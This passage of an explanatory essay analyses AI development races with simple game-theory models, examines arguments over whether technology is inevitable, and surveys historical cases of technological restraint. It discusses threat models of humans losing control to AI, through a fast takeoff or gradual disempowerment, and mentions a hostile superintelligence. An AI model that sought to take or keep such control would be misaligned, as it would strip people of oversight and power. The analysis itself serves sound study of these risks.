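Developers can also keep a pause without inspectors if they face the same choice every year. Suppose each one pauses as long as the other does, but races forever once the other cheats. A developer that cheats gains 1 in the first year, then loses 2 in every later year because it gets 1 instead of 3. If a payoff next year is worth d times as much as the same payoff now, those later losses are worth 2d/(1 − d). They equal the gain when d is one third, so the pause holds if each developer values next year's payoff at least a third as much as this year's, as almost any company or government does.

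That calculation assumes each developer notices cheating within a year. If noticing takes two years, d must be at least 0.58, and if it takes five, at least 0.80.

The prospect of a fast takeoff makes the pause much harder to sustain. Suppose a lone racer would win 30 and end the game. Pausing forever is worth 3/(1 − d), which reaches 30 only when d reaches 0.9. A company that discounts the future at 10 percent a year would have just enough reason to keep the agreement, but one that uses 15 percent would break it. The threat of retaliation would also no longer deter racing, because the loser could not retaliate.

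So people who expect a fast takeoff and think the winner will control the result have the most reason to distrust an agreement. The prize of 30 disappears if both developers believe, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that the winner would die with everyone else.

### When both sides fear a disaster

Most people in the industry are less certain than Yudkowsky. Suppose that in the original one-round game, racing can cause a disaster that hurts both developers. The chance is 10 percent if one races and 15 percent if both do. Whether a developer should race then depends on how large the loss would be.

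| Loss to each developer | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Race | Race |
| 15 | Pause | Race |
| 30 | Pause | Pause |

Racing is still worth an extra 1. If the rival pauses, racing adds 10 percentage points of risk, so pausing is better once the loss is above 10. If the rival races, racing too adds only 5 points, so pausing is better only once the loss is above 20. Between those two values, each developer should do whatever it expects the other to do, and a believable promise to pause could be enough to stop the race.

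Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same pattern in a far more detailed model. Two firms can change their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. The firms race when the danger is low and practise "pacing" when it is high, with the leader waiting for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels, either behaviour can sustain itself.

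In the model, a disaster costs the firms only their future profits. Any concern they had for the rest of the world would make pacing easier. Patience and faster safety research also help, but not always enough to prevent a race. Even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can, they may race because each expects the other to.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, competitors race however terrible the catastrophe would be if the first to finish gets a large enough advantage. The small game shows how this can happen if we change the risk to 10 percent whether one developer races or both do. A developer facing a racing rival then gains 1 by joining in and adds no danger, so the size of the disaster makes no difference to its choice.

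Much therefore depends on whether one developer makes the world safer by stopping. Stopping would help if the danger comes mainly from haste, because a leader with nobody close behind can take more time. It would help much less if the rival's project would be just as dangerous without competition.

Other researchers think the prisoner's dilemma misdescribes the situation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing overestimate what a country would gain by winning and overlook how racing encourages opponents to race too. If one side's racing would certainly make the other race, its real choice in the first table is between 3 and 1. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

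### Cutting corners to win

Developers can also keep going but take fewer precautions. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI does not cause a disaster. If a disaster happens, every team gets nothing.

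The teams also feel some enmity toward each other. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself. At an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows:

safety = lead / enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

If the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 1, its safety level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If it were any more careful, the second team would risk dropping enough of its own precautions to overtake it. If enmity falls to 0.4, the second team minds losing less, so the leader can raise its safety to 0.5. Developers could make losing less painful by promising in advance to share extreme profits, an idea that *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explores using this model.

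Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. Suppose teams have an enmity of 1, and each is equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1. With two teams, if neither knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If both know their own and each other's capabilities, the average lead is one third, and the average risk is 67 percent. With five teams, the risk is 80 percent without this information and 83 percent with it. A team that doesn't know where it stands keeps more of its precautions because it might gain nothing by giving them up, while a leader that sees a rival just behind knows it has to give up nearly all of them.

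The apparent case for secrecy depends on the winner taking everything, however small its lead. If a slightly higher score only improved a team's odds of winning, the team would gain less by dropping a precaution. The teams also choose only once, so they cannot respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh model a longer contest and find that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Developers who want to stop together therefore need openness about who is ahead, though it may be dangerous for developers who are determined to race.

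### Losing control without a takeover

Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues argued in their 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment" that competition could also take control away from people without a race to superintelligence. Like Haff, they thought large systems look after people partly because those systems need them, and they applied this to governments and cultures as well as economies. AI could weaken that need as it gets better and cheaper at working, fighting and producing ideas.

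A company might first replace some of its staff with AI and undercut its rivals, which would then have to do the same. Later, managers who insisted on reviewing every decision would slow their companies down, so competition would favour those who let AI decide. A government that got most of its revenue from automated companies would have less reason to listen to voters, just as some governments with large oil revenues have been able to ignore theirs. Meanwhile, AI would produce more and more of what people read and watch, which could make it harder for them to agree on what is going wrong.

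The paper warns that people could become unable to reverse the process, because by then they would have little left to offer that companies or governments needed. This could happen without any machine seizing power, and each decision along the way might look sensible to whoever makes it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios like this treat people as onlookers and include only feedback loops that make things worse, whereas real societies push back. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to win rules on AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may find it easier to organise than the Luddites did.

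Jedlička expects societies to split. People whose living depends on the AI industry could become "AI-loyalists", while those it pushes aside could become "anti-AI radicals", much as de Garis imagined Cosmists and Terrans. Countries would also diverge because their institutions differ. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, for example, and the Chinese Communist Party has much tighter control over companies.

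He suggests that a "social singularity" could come before the technological one. By this he means a break in society that people cause because they expect a technological singularity, and that is powerful enough to redirect or stop AI development. The prediction would then help prevent what it predicted, the reverse of what Ireland described as hyperstition.

Jedlička is right that a smooth, unopposed decline is unlikely, but it is much less clear whether the opposition would succeed. He concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and power looms spread anyway. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so a studio that could make films without writers could wait out a writers' strike. Resistance is therefore likely to be most effective early, while AI still depends on people. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a later uprising would face security forces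 that AI had made far stronger.

Conflict inside a country also doesn't by itself reduce competition between countries. If protesters force one government to slow down while others carry on, the cautious country may fall behind, and its politicians will hear Vinge's argument again. The differences between institutions that Jedlička points out make this more likely.

### What would make an agreement hold?

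Agreements are easier to keep when few developers have to take part. If each of three developers has an independent 95 percent chance of keeping its word for a year, there is an 86 percent chance that all of them do. With twenty developers, the chance falls to 36 percent. Only a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, can train the most advanced models today, so an agreement would be easier to keep now than if training became cheap enough for many others.

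The supply of chips is concentrated too. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that AI companies use, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest circuits. Governments working with these two companies could track where new chips went and cut off a developer that broke an agreement. In the game, this would raise both the chance of catching a cheat and the penalty. But a cutoff would take years to affect a developer that already had a large stock of chips, and it would matter less if researchers learned to build the same AI with far fewer chips.

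Verification is harder because inspectors can count chips but cannot easily tell from outside whether a data centre is answering customers' questions or training a new model. Better methods are even harder to detect, since a few researchers can work them out and keep them secret. Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, which gives them time to pull ahead without outsiders knowing. An agreement would probably need inspectors inside the companies, and the companies would worry that inspectors might pass their secrets to rivals.

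Shared danger gives developers a reason to accept that intrusion, provided they agree on how large the danger is. In the middle row of the disaster table, the loss is 15. A developer that thinks racing alone carries a 10 percent risk will pause if its rival does. A rival that puts the risk at 5 percent will race, because it expects to gain 1 and lose only 0.75. The cautious developer is then better off racing too, even though it still thinks the danger is just as large. Research that convinced the more optimistic developer that the risk is higher could therefore prevent a race that inspections and promises would not have stopped.

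## Would the same technologies arrive whatever people chose?

Even an agreement that stopped every AI developer would only postpone self-improving AI if somebody always makes an invention once the earlier ones it needs exist. Technological determinists think history works roughly like this, and Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, make the clearest recent case for it. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in the way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. Their argument has five steps:

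1. Inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses.
2. Once the earlier inventions exist, the next one soon follows, often from several people who know nothing of each other's work.
3. Societies that have never met develop the same basic technologies, which suggests that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.
4. People can give up a technology that has good substitutes, but not one that offers quick, overwhelming advantages.
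5. AI that fully replaces workers will offer such advantages, so it will come, and people can only hasten it or wait for others to build it.

To support the last step, they compare two ways of cleaning rooms. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, but a factory could make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They expect the same to be true of almost every job.

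Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work and sells AI developers simulated tasks for training models. Their essay ends with a job advertisement. Their commercial interest is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Their critic Luke Drago also runs an AI company, which is developing models that each serve one person.

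Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, sees the same inconsistency in them as in John Calvin, who taught that God had already decided who would be saved but still worked hard to convert people. But Barnett and colleagues claim only that full automation is bound to come eventually, and they want it sooner because they expect it to bring cures and great wealth. That position is consistent, though it implies that people have some choice about when automation comes.

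### How many orders are possible?

Inventions depend on earlier ones, but this leaves more freedom than it seems to. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes a map of over 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, with more than 1,700 links between them, or only about 1.1 per technology. The real number is higher because the map is unfinished, but a complete map would probably still allow many different histories.

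Suppose one chain of five inventions leads to better weapons and a separate chain of five leads to better defences. Each invention needs only the one before it in its own chain. As Drago puts it, "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields." People could therefore make the ten inventions in 252 different orders.

Barnett and colleagues therefore also need evidence that people make each invention almost as soon as they can.

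### How often do inventors duplicate each other?

On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both went to the American patent office with very similar designs for a telephone. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases of independent discovery. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable if the preconditions are in place. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that the sociologist Robert Merton later collected more than 260 cases and proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples".

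A list of famous simultaneous discoveries cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies of whole fields instead. Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) examines about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970.

| What researchers examined | Share with an independent duplicate |
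|---|---|
| Scientists' current projects, 1966 survey | About 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| American patents, from disputes decided 1998–2014 | About 0.02% |
| Major inventions, counting successes and near-successes | 38% |
| Major inventions, also counting failed attempts and workable descriptions | 55% |

The rates differ so much mainly because important problems attract more people. Suppose the person working on an ordinary idea drops it, and somebody else has a 2 to 3 percent chance of publishing it each year. Clancy estimates a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody will have published it after twenty years. For an important idea, the yearly chance might be 10 percent, and the chance that it is still unpublished after twenty years is then only 12 percent. He concludes that the major developments in science and technology are robust to such choices, but the smaller ones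 are not.

Potter's percentages depend on difficult judgments. He left out Thomas Hancock's method of hardening rubber because Hancock had studied a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. It is often unclear, though, who knew about whose work. He counted the steam turbine as a duplicate although Charles Parsons and Gustaf de Laval built different types. Researchers who describe inventions more broadly will find more duplicates.

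Potter also asked the AI model Claude to estimate when 166 of these inventions first became possible. According to extracts on the blog (Roughly) Daily, 64 percent appeared within 50 years of the earliest plausible date. Thirty took more than a century, but 29 of those were invented before 1900, so delays seem to have shortened. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) calls it reassuring that most useful technologies arrive soon after they become possible.

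A problem with this conclusion is that Potter started from a list of inventions that turned out to matter, which could not include useful devices nobody has thought of. His figures show that the inventions people made usually came quickly, but they cannot show how many possible inventions people missed.

### What did the rivals have in common?

Duplicate discoveries are good evidence that no single inventor was necessary. If Bell had become a full-time teacher, somebody else would have patented a telephone within a few years. But duplicate discoveries are much weaker evidence that a whole society's choices made no difference, because rival inventors usually lived under similar conditions.

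Bell and Gray had both been trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire at once, which telegraph companies badly wanted. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult, who found the same way to make aluminium in 1886, both relied on electricity that dynamos had recently made cheaper. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley attributes many simultaneous inventions to changes in demand or to new or cheaper materials, both of which a society can influence.

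Barnett and colleagues quote Merton to support their argument, but Merton was more careful. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that independent discoverers respond to "much the same social and intellectual forces". He thought a discovery was inevitable only under certain conditions, including that enough scientists were working on the problem. He warned that if funders paid for only one or two projects, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

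A collective choice can affect whether a technology arrives far more than one inventor's choice can. Suppose ten teams are working on a problem and each has an independent 30 percent chance of solving it within a decade. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97 percent. If one team gives up, that chance falls only to 96 percent, but if a change in the law or in funding stops nine teams, it falls to 30 percent.

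Wars have separated scientists long enough to test what happens when they share less. During the First World War, citations of work from enemy countries fell by 85 percent. Clancy reports that the two sides' papers became less similar in subject each year until the war ended, and did not fully converge afterwards. At the end of the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem he had been unable to solve for twenty years to a Soviet mathematician, and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

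Both sides in the Cold War built long-range missiles, nuclear submarines and computers. This fits Clancy's view that the most important ideas are the most likely to appear twice, though each side also spied on the other and copied what it could.

The history of AI is similarly mixed. Barnett and colleagues estimate from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed in about 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 only two years later. But the supply of AI chips depends partly on how much people decide to spend on them, so the 2020 date was itself partly a result of people's choices.

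Drago points to other decisions that sped up AI. Google chose to publish the design behind modern language models, and rich donors pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI when it was a non-profit. He thinks choices like these brought general AI decades closer. That is probably an overestimate, since Google was also training very large language models by 2022, but the choices may well have brought it several years closer.

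### Societies that never met

Isolated societies are a better test because they cannot copy each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues note that both had irrigated fields, cities laid out in grids, money, the number zero, tax collectors and standing armies.

Some of these similarities are less independent than they look. The Spanish learned about zero from Arab scholars, who had learned about it from India, and Spain's crops and alphabet descended from inventions in the Near East. The Americas should therefore be compared with all the connected societies of Europe, Asia and North Africa together, which gives only two cases. The evidence is strongest for farming, which began independently in several parts of the world, including the Near East, China, Mexico and New Guinea.

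Separate societies sometimes made the same inventions at very different times. People in Mesopotamia were writing by about 3200 BC, and people in Mesoamerica started more than two thousand years later. The order varied too. The Incas governed perhaps ten million people, with a census and a huge road network, but had no writing in the usual sense and kept records on knotted cords. Nobody in the Americas smelted iron before Europeans arrived.

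Drago's best example is the wheel. Mesoamericans put wheels on small clay figures but did not use them for transport. The lack of large animals to pull carts may explain much of this, but Drago replies that people could still have used handcarts and wheelbarrows. If Barnett and colleagues answer that wheels were less useful there, they have to accept that the same knowledge leads to different technologies when people have different incentives. Mesoamericans could not have chosen to have draft animals, but governments can change some incentives with taxes, laws and subsidies.

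An invention can also have different effects in different places. Bi Sheng made movable type in China about 400 years before Johannes Gutenberg did in Germany. Chinese printers needed thousands of different characters, so carving whole pages in wood was often cheaper. Printers in Europe needed only a few dozen letters, and movable type soon transformed publishing there.

Barnett and colleagues compare these parallel histories to evolution. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved camera-like eyes, in which a lens focuses light onto a retina. But flies have compound eyes made of many small units, so even eyes have more than one good design. Zimmerman (2026) recounts a related objection to the writer Kevin Kelly, who also thinks technology follows a largely inevitable path. The biologist Jerry Coyne pointed out to him that evolution itself depends heavily on chance. Kelly admits in *Progression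 of the Inevitable* that convincing proof would require running history again.

### Can an early choice last?

Economists call a process path dependent if its outcome depends on what happened early on, even after the reasons for those early events have disappeared. The economist Paul David popularized the usual example, the QWERTY keyboard, in 1985. Remington began selling typewriters with roughly this layout in the 1870s. Typists learned the layout because offices used it, which gave offices a reason to keep buying machines that had it.

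Suppose an office gains 10 from layout A and 12 from layout B, plus 1 for every other office that already uses the same layout. If three offices have A and none has B, the next office gets 13 from A and 12 from B, so it chooses A, and A's lead grows. All the offices would have been better off if the first few had chosen B.

David thought something like this had happened. August Dvorak had patented a different layout in 1936, and US Navy tests in the 1940s suggested that typists who switched to it would soon make up the cost of retraining. In 1990 the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that the tests were badly designed and that Dvorak had probably been involved in them. They cited a 1956 government study that found no good reason to switch, and concluded there was little evidence that an inferior keyboard had won the market.

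Their criticism weakens David's claim that markets get stuck with bad technologies, but it doesn't help the determinists much. If the two layouts are about equally good, efficiency cannot explain why almost everyone uses QWERTY, and the explanation has to include who sold what first.

Early choices can decide between technologies of similar value, but they are less likely to hold back one that is far better. If layout B were worth 20 instead of 12, a lead of three offices would not keep A ahead. Barnett and colleagues think the same is true of robots, which they consider far better than human cleaners with better tools.

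Drago hopes AI tools that help workers can stay competitive, partly because technologies get cheaper as companies make more of them. Suppose each doubling of total production cuts a product's cost by 20 percent, which is roughly what happened with solar panels. A product that costs twice as much as its rival would catch up after a little more than three doublings, if the rival's cost stayed the same. People who pay for a technology early can therefore help it win. But AI that replaces workers would get cheaper in the same way, and companies are already spending heavily on it. Drago thinks supporters of tools that help workers have to act soon, because people who have lost their jobs will not be able to buy them.

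### Will people eventually build everything they can?

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is more cautious than the claim Barnett and colleagues make. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture concerns capabilities, so it does not imply that people will use any particular design, and it does not include dates.

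Suppose somebody has a 5 percent chance of building a certain technology in each decade. The chance that it will exist is then 40 percent after a century and 99 percent after a thousand years. A delay of several generations is therefore compatible with the conjecture. The calculation assumes that the chance per decade does not fall over time. If it halved every decade, perhaps because governments kept getting better at preventing the technology, the total chance would stay below 10 percent however long people waited.

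A catastrophe could also stop development, and avoiding one has sometimes seemed to depend on a single person. In September 1983, Soviet computers showed five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. Nobody knows whether a different report would have led to war, but a war would have made the later history of technology very different. Cases like this show that individuals can matter enormously, but mainly by affecting whether a society survives to keep inventing. They are weak evidence that a surviving society would invent different things.

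Barnett and colleagues say that people can delay a technology with quick, overwhelming advantages but cannot refuse it permanently. They don't count nuclear power as a counterexample because it has substitutes, or human cloning because its benefits would take decades to appear. Drago calls the claim unfalsifiable, since Barnett and colleagues could say that the advantages of any technology people gave up were too small. To make the claim testable, they would have to judge how useful a technology is before finding out whether people refused it.

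### Choosing what comes first

If people will eventually build both a dangerous technology and a defence against it, they can still try to build the defence first. Bostrom called this differential technological development. He wanted people to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them.

Suppose a new weapon arrives in year 10 and a defence against it in year 20, with a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each year in between. The total risk over those ten years is 18 percent. If extra funding brings the defence forward to year 12, the risk falls to 4 percent, even though people have both technologies by year 20 either way.

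Yudkowsky's early plan to build superintelligence before nanotechnology shows how this approach can go wrong, because he later decided that superintelligence was the more dangerous of the two.

It can also be hard to speed up only the safe technology. Researchers developed a way to train AI on people's ratings of its answers, partly so that it would do what people want, and the same method helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. A program that finds security weaknesses for companies to repair can also find them for an attacker.

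Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in a 2023 essay, "My Techno-Optimism". He shared the e/acc movement's enthusiasm for technology but wanted people to choose its direction. He favoured technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools that help people judge whether claims are true. He also wanted defences that do not put a central authority in charge, since that authority could itself become a threat.

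Much of this would be worth doing even if superintelligence never arrived, and a country can start without waiting for its rivals. But clean air and secure software would probably not stop a hostile superintelligence for long. Buterin seems to have recognised this, because in 2025 he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, to gain time in an emergency.

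### What is left to choose?

The evidence supports different answers for whether people build technologies, when, in what order and in what form. These choices also require different numbers of people to cooperate.

| Choice | How open it seems | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone ever builds it | Least open, if many people can see its value | Nearly everyone able to build it, for as long as it stays possible |
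| When | Open by years, sometimes much longer | Governments or the main funders |
| In what order | Open when neither technology needs the other | Funders of the one that should come first |
| In what form | Most open when several designs work about equally well | Early builders and buyers |

Many people pursue self-improving AI at once because they can see in advance how valuable it would be, so one researcher or company giving up will make little difference to whether it arrives. Barnett and colleagues are right about that, but wrong to conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten it. Delaying it by twenty years could give people enough time to learn how to control it, even if somebody builds it in the end.

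Once an intelligence explosion began, it would be harder to choose the order in which technologies arrive. If automated researchers worked twenty times as fast as people, a ten-year gap between a weapon and the defence against it would shrink to six months. The world would spend less time without the defence, but people would have only six months to notice the weapon and agree on a response. Some defences would not speed up as much, because factories still have to make vaccines and people have to agree to take them. Those defences would have to be ready before the explosion began.

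## When have people stopped or redirected a technology?

Barnett and colleagues rest much of their argument on a rule about history. They write that efforts to prevent a technology's development "will fail" if the technology gives its adopters quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. One way to test this rule is to look at cases of restraint, in which people decided not to develop or use a technology that was feasible and would have benefited its adopters.

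A fifty-year ban is weak evidence that people can stop or redirect a technology if hardly anyone wanted it. The strength of each case therefore depends on how much advantage the technology offered and how soon, whether people had substitutes, whether outsiders could detect violations, who enforced the restraint, and how long it lasted.

### Cloned and gene-edited children

Dolly the sheep, born in Scotland in July 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Scientists removed the nuclei from 277 eggs and replaced them with the contents of udder cells, and one egg produced a live lamb. Dozens of countries then banned using this method to make a child. The United Nations called for a worldwide ban in 2005, in a non-binding declaration that 34 countries voted against. A company linked to a religious sect announced a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced any evidence, and thirty years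 after Dolly's birth nobody has shown that a cloned person exists.

People gave up little by not cloning humans. Couples who cannot conceive can use IVF or a donor, and a government that cloned its best physicist would wait about 25 years for the clone to finish university. Cloning also works badly in primates. In work published in 2018, Chinese researchers put 79 cloned monkey embryos into 21 surrogates and got two surviving babies. Few doctors would accept those odds for a human child, even if cloning were legal.

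In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics could already prevent him from passing it on by washing his sperm. A Chinese court sentenced the scientist to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited embryos. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

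By the end of 2025, no other scientist had publicly confirmed such a birth. But the ban is hard to police, because the work needs little more than an ordinary fertility laboratory, and the world learned about the twins only after they were born. Pressure on the ban is growing. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive said it had raised nearly $30 million to study whether editing embryos could be made safe. Parents can already avoid passing on most serious single-gene diseases by screening embryos and choosing a healthy one. If editing could also make children much healthier or cleverer than screening could, the ban would be seriously tested for the first time.

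### The gases that damaged the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which first limited CFCs and later phased them out.

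Emissions of CFC-11, one of the main ozone-depleting gases, peaked at roughly 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s. Between 2002 and 2012 they averaged about 54,000 tonnes a year, a fall of about 85 percent. Much of what remained was leaking from old foam and equipment.

Several things made this easier than most bans. Chemical companies developed substitutes, and the largest producer, DuPont, came to support a phase-out. Treaty members restricted trade with nonmembers, and rich members helped poorer ones pay for the change. Outsiders could also detect cheating from far away, because CFCs spread throughout the atmosphere.

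In 2018 American government scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012, although countries claimed to be making almost none. Researchers used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about 52,000 tonnes. The ozone layer could recover from a breach that went undetected for more than five years, but inspectors who took that long to find a secret AI project might be far too late.

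### The secret Soviet germ programme

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. President Richard Nixon's advisers thought that the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and that developing them would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it took effect in 1975. It banned developing, producing or stockpiling the weapons but had no inspectors.

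The Soviet government signed the treaty and greatly expanded its programme. From about 1974 it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to develop medicines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* cites the programme as the best example of a government secretly doing something that most people consider unethical.

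The treaty had no inspectors, and it failed to stop the Soviet biological weapons programme for almost two decades. The United States suspected cheating after Sverdlovsk but did not restart its own programme, although the prisoner's dilemma would predict a race. The most likely reason is that the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it lost little by holding back.

### Kennedy's forecast

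Countries that gave up nuclear weapons sacrificed much more. In March 1963, when four countries had them, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that many others would acquire them too (*The President's News Conference*, 1963).

| Year | Countries Kennedy feared would have nuclear weapons | Countries that had them |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7 |
| 2026 | No forecast | 9 |

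The third column includes Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and India from its first test in 1974. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces*, a count by a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists nine nuclear-armed states at the start of 2026: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

Kennedy expected the weapons to spread "unless we are successful", and he was explaining why he kept working for a ban on nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on a partial ban that summer, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. The low count therefore does not show that Kennedy was wrong, because he may have correctly described a danger that governments then reduced.

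More than thirty countries have had a nuclear weapons programme or seriously considered one, and most stopped. Sweden gave up its plans in the 1960s. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent Russia the warheads they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

Many of these countries had a substitute for their own nuclear weapons in the United States' promise to defend them. Outsiders could also often detect a breach, because bomb fuel takes large plants to produce, seismometers can detect a test, and international inspectors visit declared sites. But the inspectors missed a large secret programme in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War. Enforcement has been uneven, since it has depended heavily on what the great powers wanted, and none of them has given up its own nuclear weapons.

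The number of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,187, by SIPRI's count. It is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads, and SIPRI expects that countries will soon add new warheads faster than old ones are dismantled.

This restraint is now under strain. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026 with no successor, according to nuclear-news' *‘Nuclear weapons do not make us safer’* (2026). Seventy-five countries have joined a newer treaty that bans nuclear weapons completely, but none of them is nuclear-armed. The German broadcaster DW reports that more governments are relying on nuclear weapons for their defence, and that policy has changed drastically in Finland and Sweden, which used to support disarmament. By October, Japan's defence minister wanted to keep all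 options open, including nuclear arms, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News October 1, 2026* (2026). These shifts may have been encouraged by the experience of Ukraine, which Russia invaded after it had given up its inherited warheads in exchange for assurances about its borders.

### The encryption controls that collapsed

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. The government usually approved software for sale abroad only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits.

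Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A machine that tried a billion keys a second would get through every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes, but trying every 128-bit key would take it hundreds of billions of times the age of the universe. Banks and online shops could use the longer keys immediately, and no other technology protected their customers nearly as well.

The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon circulated abroad. The US government investigated him for three years and dropped the matter in 1996 without charging him. Barnett and colleagues say the government prosecuted developers, but it did not do so in this case, which is the best known. Zimmermann's supporters printed the program's code in books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild it.

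Meanwhile, the government promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while officials kept a copy of the keys. Hardly anybody bought it. In 2000 the government dropped most of the export limits.

These controls were unlikely to work. Anyone could copy the software for free without leaving a trace that an inspector could find, foreign companies could write their own, and only one government was trying hard to enforce the controls. They still had some effect. For several years, people outside the United States mostly used browsers with weak keys. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, which let attackers break into connections that should have been safe.

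### Did Japan give up the gun?

Tokugawa Japan is a common example of technological restraint. Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies used them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that the country then went back to the sword for more than two centuries. He thought the samurai disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman, and he described how the ruling shoguns brought gunmaking under their control.

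Later historians have disputed much of this. Lords kept guns in their castles, and farmers owned many, which they used to frighten boar and deer away from their crops. David Howell, a historian of Japan, has described how common these guns were in villages. The main change was that guns stopped improving. The civil wars had ended by 1615, and no foreign power seriously threatened Japan for the next two centuries, so its rulers had little use for better guns. After American warships arrived in 1853, the rulers began buying and making modern weapons within a few years.

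Even on Perrin's account, Japan is poor evidence that a country can refuse a weapon its rivals are using, because for most of that time it had no such rivals.

### How public money made solar power cheap

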